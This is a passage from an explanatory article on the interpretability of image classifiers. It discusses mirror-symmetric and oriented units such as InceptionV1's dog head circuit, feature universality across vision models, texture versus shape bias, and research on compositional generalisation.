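The design has equal numbers of unchanged and sign-reversing features, like a layer made up entirely of pairs. A layer with $p$ pairs and $q$ symmetric units has $p + q$ unchanged features but only $p$ sign-reversing ones. According to Bökman and colleagues, ordinary classifiers often learn more unchanged features than sign-reversing ones, so they must contain many symmetric units. The two numbers were often equal in networks trained to describe key points in a picture, a task where direction matters more.

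Olah and colleagues had earlier built rotations into a network loosely based on InceptionV1, with 16 rotated copies for half of its units. They did not try to tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. It still learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and oriented fur detectors in mixed3b, which is some evidence that these features do not depend on the details of one network. They report no counterpart of the dog head circuit.

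### Matching features across networks

A more direct test of universality is to match the features of different networks and see which ones recur. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They ran 22,248 pictures of objects through each model and measured how similar the activations in its second-to-last layer were for every pair of pictures. They then broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions, which work like features. A dimension for animals, for example, has high values for pictures of animals and values near zero for the rest. They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and scored each dimension by how well it recurred across models.

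After a correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 means a perfect match in every other model. People who looked at the top pictures for a sample of dimensions could make sense of nearly all the widely shared ones. They labelled 80% of these as showing a common kind of object, with or without a common appearance. Among the least shared dimensions, 78% had no pattern people could recognise. Neither architecture nor training data explained which models had more of the shared dimensions.

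This is much better evidence for universality than the handful of examples from 2020, and it extends to transformers. But it is evidence that networks share concepts such as animals and food, and even a perfect match on those wouldn't show how each network detects them. One model could combine left-facing and right-facing cases while another relied on symmetric parts, and both could have the same animal dimension.

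The method is also poorly suited to finding features for facing direction. Most of the analysis uses a layer close to the output, where a classifier has probably discarded direction. A feature for left-facing animals would group pictures of many kinds of animal, but the raters could label a dimension only as semantic, visual, both or neither, none of which identifies direction. Mahner and colleagues repeated the ratings at three earlier depths, where a direction feature would be more likely to survive, but used the same four labels.

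It is unclear whether anyone has matched a left-facing animal detector in one network to one in another. A search could start by subtracting each unit's response to a mirrored photograph from its response to the original. Symmetric units and joined units such as 418 have a difference near zero when their responses are averaged over positions, so this would exclude them. The remaining units could be matched between networks, such as InceptionV1 and a vision transformer, by how strongly their differences correlate over a large set of animal photographs. The set should include shifted copies to rule out units that only detect position.

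## What the pattern says about compositional structure

"Compositional" has two meanings in vision research, and the dog head circuit in InceptionV1 fits the first much better than the second. In the first, a whole consists of parts in a set arrangement, as a head in profile has its snout on one side and its neck on the other. In the second, a network represents factors such as category and viewpoint separately and can recombine them freely. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) illustrates the second meaning with a system that represents "blue circle" compositionally if it can represent blue without circle and circle without blue.

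### An OR of two ANDs

A union over left-facing and right-facing heads has the logical form "(eye, snout and neck in their left-facing positions) OR (eye, snout and neck in the mirrored positions)". In symbols, this is

$$\big[\,e(q_e) \wedge s(q_s) \wedge n(q_n)\,\big] \;\vee\; \big[\,e(\bar q_e) \wedge s(\bar q_s) \wedge n(\bar q_n)\,\big]$$

where $e(q_e)$ is true if there is an eye at position $q_e$, and $\bar q_e$ is the mirrored position. The signs $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean AND and OR.

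A detector for a jumble of parts reverses the order of the two operations, applying OR before AND. Even a strict one, which requires every kind of part, computes "(an eye on either side) AND (a snout on either side) AND (a neck on either side)". This formula accepts $2^3 = 8$ arrangements, only two of which are real heads. With $m$ parts, it accepts $2^m$. Real units only approximate either formula because they add up graded evidence, so a very strong response to a snout can make up for a missing neck.

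The union is therefore compositional in the first sense, because the arrangement of the parts matters. It is not fully compositional in the second sense, because each oriented detector ties direction to category. A left-facing dog head unit is inactive for a left-facing car, so later layers can't get "left" from it without also getting "dog". The joined unit signals "dog head" regardless of direction, so the circuit isolates category but not direction.

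### What separate cases cost

Suppose a network has to represent $K$ categories in $V$ views. With a separate detector for every combination it needs $K \times V$ units, while a factored code needs only about $K + V$, one for each category and one for each view. These are the numbers for ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, leaving out the units that join the cases:

| Arrangement | 2 directions | 8 directions |
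|---|---|---|
| A detector for each breed in each direction | 240 | 960 |
| Oriented detectors for each of ten groups of breeds, plus one unit per breed | 140 | 200 |
| One set of oriented detectors for all dogs, plus one unit per breed | 122 | 128 |
| Fully factored code | 122 | 128 |

The block mixed4b has 512 units for everything it detects, so 240 would take up nearly half of it and 960 wouldn't fit. InceptionV1 seems to avoid needing most of these units by sharing detectors between breeds. Its oriented detectors, as far as anyone has described them, respond to dog heads in general, not to the heads of one breed. All 120 breeds can use the same left/right pair, and the network can then identify a whippet by combining the joined head unit with evidence from fur, ears and build. Breeds with unusual profiles, such as bulldogs, may still need their own pair, so the row with ten groups is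 perhaps more realistic.

Sharing a detector across breeds also gives it more training data. If whippets face left as often as right, a detector for left-facing whippets could learn from at most half of one class, or 366 to 650 photographs. A detector for left-facing dogs of any breed could learn from 44,000 or more.

A factored code can also fail to represent which features belong together. If a whippet facing left and a poodle facing right overlap in the picture, the units for whippet, poodle, left and right are all active, and they would be just as active if the two dogs had swapped directions. Detectors for each combination of breed and direction don't have this problem. Convolution makes the problem less serious for a factored code, because the network computes its units separately at each position.

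### Separate templates for separate views

Before neural networks took over object detection, engineers built unions over cases by hand. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, describe a system from 2010 that represents a category by several components, each with a coarse template for the whole object and finer templates for its parts. The score of component $c$ with its main template at position $p_0$ is

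$$\text{score}_c(p_0) = b_c + m_0(p_0) + \sum_i \max_{p_i}\big[\,m_i(p_i) - \text{cost}_i(p_i - p_0)\,\big]$$

Here $m_i$ measures how well template $i$ matches the picture, and the penalty grows as a part moves away from its usual place. The sum works roughly like an AND. The system then takes the highest score of any component, which works like an OR. Its bicycle model has one component for side views and another for frontal or nearly frontal views.

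The designers of deformable part models chose the number of components. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013) explain in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* that they started each component from training examples with similar width-to-height ratios. InceptionV1 divided dog heads into cases without such help.

The separate cases in the Deformable Parts Model may have mattered more than its movable parts. In *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012) improved detection considerably by using more components and grouping the training examples by appearance. With these components, they got results almost as good as the original system's even when the parts could not move. This is some evidence that dividing a category into cases is useful in itself, at least for templates this simple.

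### Do classifiers need the arrangement at all?

The rival view is that image classifiers mostly recognise textures and small parts, wherever they appear in the image. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this sceptical literature in 2020, and complained that people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with the object.

Two results from 2019 did much to popularize the sceptical view. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that adds up evidence from small patches regardless of their position. With patches of 33×33 pixels, the correct label was among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. Patches of 17×17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. This shows that a classifier can do well without using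 the overall arrangement of an image, but not that ordinary classifiers ignore it. A 33-pixel patch can also contain a small left-facing snout, so even BagNet could have some oriented detectors.

The other result came from Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to choose the label that matched the texture, while people tended to choose the one that matched the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise several objections to this experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it still contained pieces of outline. The people also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

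Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a dozen networks on 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | 3×3 grid shuffled | 6×6 grid shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
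|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet50 is probably the network in this table most similar to InceptionV1. Smoothing away texture reduced its accuracy by about a fifth, while the finer shuffle reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

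Whether shuffling breaks up a dog's head depends on the size of the squares. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the coarse grid has squares about 75 pixels wide and the fine grid about 37. The coarse shuffle can leave a small head intact, with its snout still on the correct side of its neck, but the fine shuffle would usually break it up. The results are thus what one would expect from a network that detects heads and similar arrangements of parts but is not very sensitive to where they are in the picture. AlexNet's mirror-symmetric units are also consistent with this, since they kept most of their tuning when researchers shuffled pieces of objects.

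Comparing the fine grid with BagNet's 33-pixel patches doesn't establish that ordinary networks use much more than small patches. Only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches fit inside a single 37-pixel square, so nearly all the others contain a seam between unrelated pieces, which could mislead BagNet as well. Burgert and colleagues also concede that shuffling creates artificial edges. The strong claim that convolutional networks use only texture now looks wrong, but much of what the older ones do can still reasonably be described as using an unordered collection of medium-sized parts.

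### Units as logical formulas

If units compute ANDs and ORs, a program might be able to find the formulas. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They used pictures in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "blue". For each unit, they marked the places where its activations were in the top 0.5%, then searched for a combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covered the same places.

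Their measure of fit is intersection over union, the area that the unit and the formula share divided by the area that either covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

The average was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Some increase was inevitable, since the best long formula can't fit worse than the best short one unless the search fails to find it. The fit is still loose at 0.099. If the unit and the formula each cover 100 pixels, they share only 18.

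The formulas still help identify what kind of OR a unit computes. One unit that looked like a bullring detector responded to many kinds of sports field, including baseball fields and tennis courts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% combined concepts in a meaningful way, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 combined concepts with related names and 28 combined things that look alike but have unrelated names. For example, one formula joined "cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. The other 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

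So units that combine several cases of one thing, as the dog head units do, seem to be common. But Mu and Andreas's method can't find the formula for a dog head, because it has no spatial relations. They left operators such as ABOVE and BELOW for later work. Without some equivalent of "left of", the method can't distinguish a union of two arrangements from the same parts jumbled together.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the original formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and they extend the method to several activation ranges. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), the original search also isn't guaranteed to find the best formula.

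### Can one part of a rule survive without the other?

A formula describes what a unit responds to but not how the network computes the response. Lepori and colleagues tested the computation more directly, using rules with two conditions. In one task, a network was given four pictures, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. It could learn "inside" and "touching" separately or learn a single template for the combination.

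After training a network to over 99% accuracy, the researchers searched its weights for a small subnetwork that could judge "inside" but not "touching", then removed it from the full network. If the network handles the two conditions separately, the removal should impair its judgment of "inside" and mostly spare "touching", but if it learned only a template, the removal should impair both about equally.

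The ResNet50 tests used three rules, formed from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. In one rule, both conditions had clearly separate subnetworks. In the rule that combined number and touching, "touching" had its own small subnetwork, but number was more diffuse. Three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights, so this control removes a good part of the apparent evidence. The vision transformer couldn't learn any of the tasks well enough to test.

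This is modest evidence that ordinary training can produce separate parts for separate conditions. The test works like silencing one pathway of the dog head circuit, except that the circuit joins its cases with OR and these rules join their conditions with AND. Even if the two pathways passed the test, we still wouldn't know whether either one separates "left" from "dog".

Lepori and colleagues also explain why failing on new combinations doesn't prove that a network lacks compositional structure. A system with separate representations of colour and shape could still call a blue circle red if it has learned that blue is very rare.

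### Categories from unfamiliar viewpoints

Still, the second kind of compositionality should help with new combinations of category and view. A network with a separate detector for each category in each view has no detector for a combination missing from its training pictures, while a network that represents category and view separately should be able to handle it.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this with several sets of pictures. One set has 15,000 rendered street scenes that show five car models from five ranges of angle, making 25 combinations. The researchers held out five combinations so that each model and each range was missing once. They then trained networks to name both the model and the angle, using pictures from some or all of the other 20 combinations. The training total was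 always 3,400 pictures.

Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the training pictures covered more combinations, even though there were fewer pictures of each. Accuracy also rose when the researchers added combinations in order of increasing distance from the held-out ones, so the improvement was not just due to the new training angles being closer to the held-out angles.

Two separate networks, one for the model and one for the angle, did much better on new combinations than a single network with shared convolutional layers. The gap appeared with several architectures, including Inception-V3, and extra units didn't close it. The separate networks still did better with one-eighth as many units. On familiar combinations the shared network was as good or slightly better, so ordinary test accuracy would not have shown the separate networks' advantage.

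To see what the units were doing, Madan and colleagues scored each one in the last convolutional layer for selectivity and invariance. Let $\hat a$ be a unit's average activation for its preferred category and $\bar a$ its average for all others. Then

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the unit's highest and lowest activations across views of its preferred category. For units that prefer a view, category and view swap roles. The specialisation score $\Gamma$ is 1 for a unit that responds to one category in every view, or to one view of every category.

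Applied to an idealised version of the dog head circuit, with cats as the only other category, the score gives:

| Unit | Dog left | Dog right | Cat left | Cat right | $S$ | $I$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing dog head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joined dog head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any animal facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The oriented detector gets the lowest possible score and the joined unit gets the highest, even though the joined unit is built from oriented detectors. A union over cases can therefore be a step towards a factored code, though it supplies only the part that represents category.

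In the shared networks, about half the units were more selective for category and the other half for view. The scores rose with the number of training combinations, much as accuracy did, and were higher in the separate networks. The researchers conclude that specialised units let the networks handle new combinations. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't show whether earlier layers built the invariant units from separate cases.

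Networks can also transfer what they learn about views from one object to another. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 objects, such as individual airplanes. The training images showed 10 to 40 of these from every angle and the rest from only a narrow range. The more objects the images showed from every angle, the better the networks recognised the others from new angles. This also worked when the objects shown from every angle were airplanes and the others were abstract figures made of blocks.

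The transfer worked mainly for small turns and for rotations in the plane of the picture, and sometimes for views with the same outline, such as an airplane's front and back. A formula based on these three conditions predicted which new angles would be easier, with a correlation above 0.8. Units in the second-to-last layer that responded alike to different views of the fully seen objects tended to do the same for the other objects, as expected if the objects share detectors. Cooper and colleagues found the same patterns in convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A dog's left and right profiles differ by a half turn in depth, which mirrors its asymmetric outline, and the experiments don't isolate that case.

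### Representations that add up

More recent work gives the second sense of compositionality a precise form. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, call a representation linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of a vector for each factor:

$$u_{\text{breed},\,\text{direction}} = u_{\text{breed}} + u_{\text{direction}}$$

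It is then possible to calculate a combination that never occurred in training. For example, a network that has seen whippets only from the left, but poodles from both sides, should satisfy

$$u_{\text{whippet, right}} = u_{\text{whippet, left}} + u_{\text{poodle, right}} - u_{\text{poodle, left}}$$

Suppose we try to represent a right-facing whippet by adding the vectors for a left-facing whippet and a right-facing poodle, then subtracting the vector for a left-facing poodle. With one unit each for whippet, poodle, left and right, this gives (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) − (0,1,1,0) = (1,0,0,1), which is correct. With a separate unit for each breed in each direction, it gives (1,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,1) − (0,0,1,0) = (1,0,−1,1), when it should give (0,1,0,0).

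A left/right pair shared by all breeds passes the test, because its two units represent "left" and "right" for every breed. The pair fails the test across dogs and cats if cats have their own pair. Whether InceptionV1 has a factored code for direction therefore depends on how widely it shares its oriented detectors. Bozoukov's left-facing and right-facing features in mixed4b respond to animals and not just dogs, which suggests that some of the sharing may extend beyond one species. The direct check is to subtract the activations for right-facing photographs from those for left-facing ones, and see whether the difference is the same for whippets, poodles, cats and cars.

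Uselis and colleagues proved that with a linearly factored representation, two combinations for each value of a factor are enough to get all the others right. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 combinations out of 100. They then trained ResNet-50s on simple pictures to find out when networks learn such a representation. Training on more varied combinations helped, but adding more pictures of the same combinations didn't. With little variety, the networks relied on misleading shortcuts. With more, they could distinguish the factors but didn't represent them additively. The representation became linearly factored only when variety was high.

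ImageNet's photographs probably show most breeds facing both left and right, and random flips would guarantee it. So the network has seen nearly every combination of breed and direction, which favours compositional structure. But ImageNet's labels don't include direction, whereas Uselis and colleagues trained on labels for both factors, so ImageNet training does less to make the network represent direction as a separate factor.

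Large pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues found that DINO, which learns from pictures without labels, and CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that any model that generalises in this way must represent factors additively and in nearly perpendicular directions. Models in the CLIP and SigLIP families partly do, and those that come closer tend to handle new combinations better.

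Size alone hasn't stopped accuracy from dropping on unseen combinations, according to *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026). Building the separation into the architecture helps, but it can add many parameters. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 models and report that networks with fully separate parts for each attribute needed 600% more parameters than ordinary ones. Their design, which shares most of the network between attributes, needed only 16% more and improved accuracy over the baselines by 23.43%.
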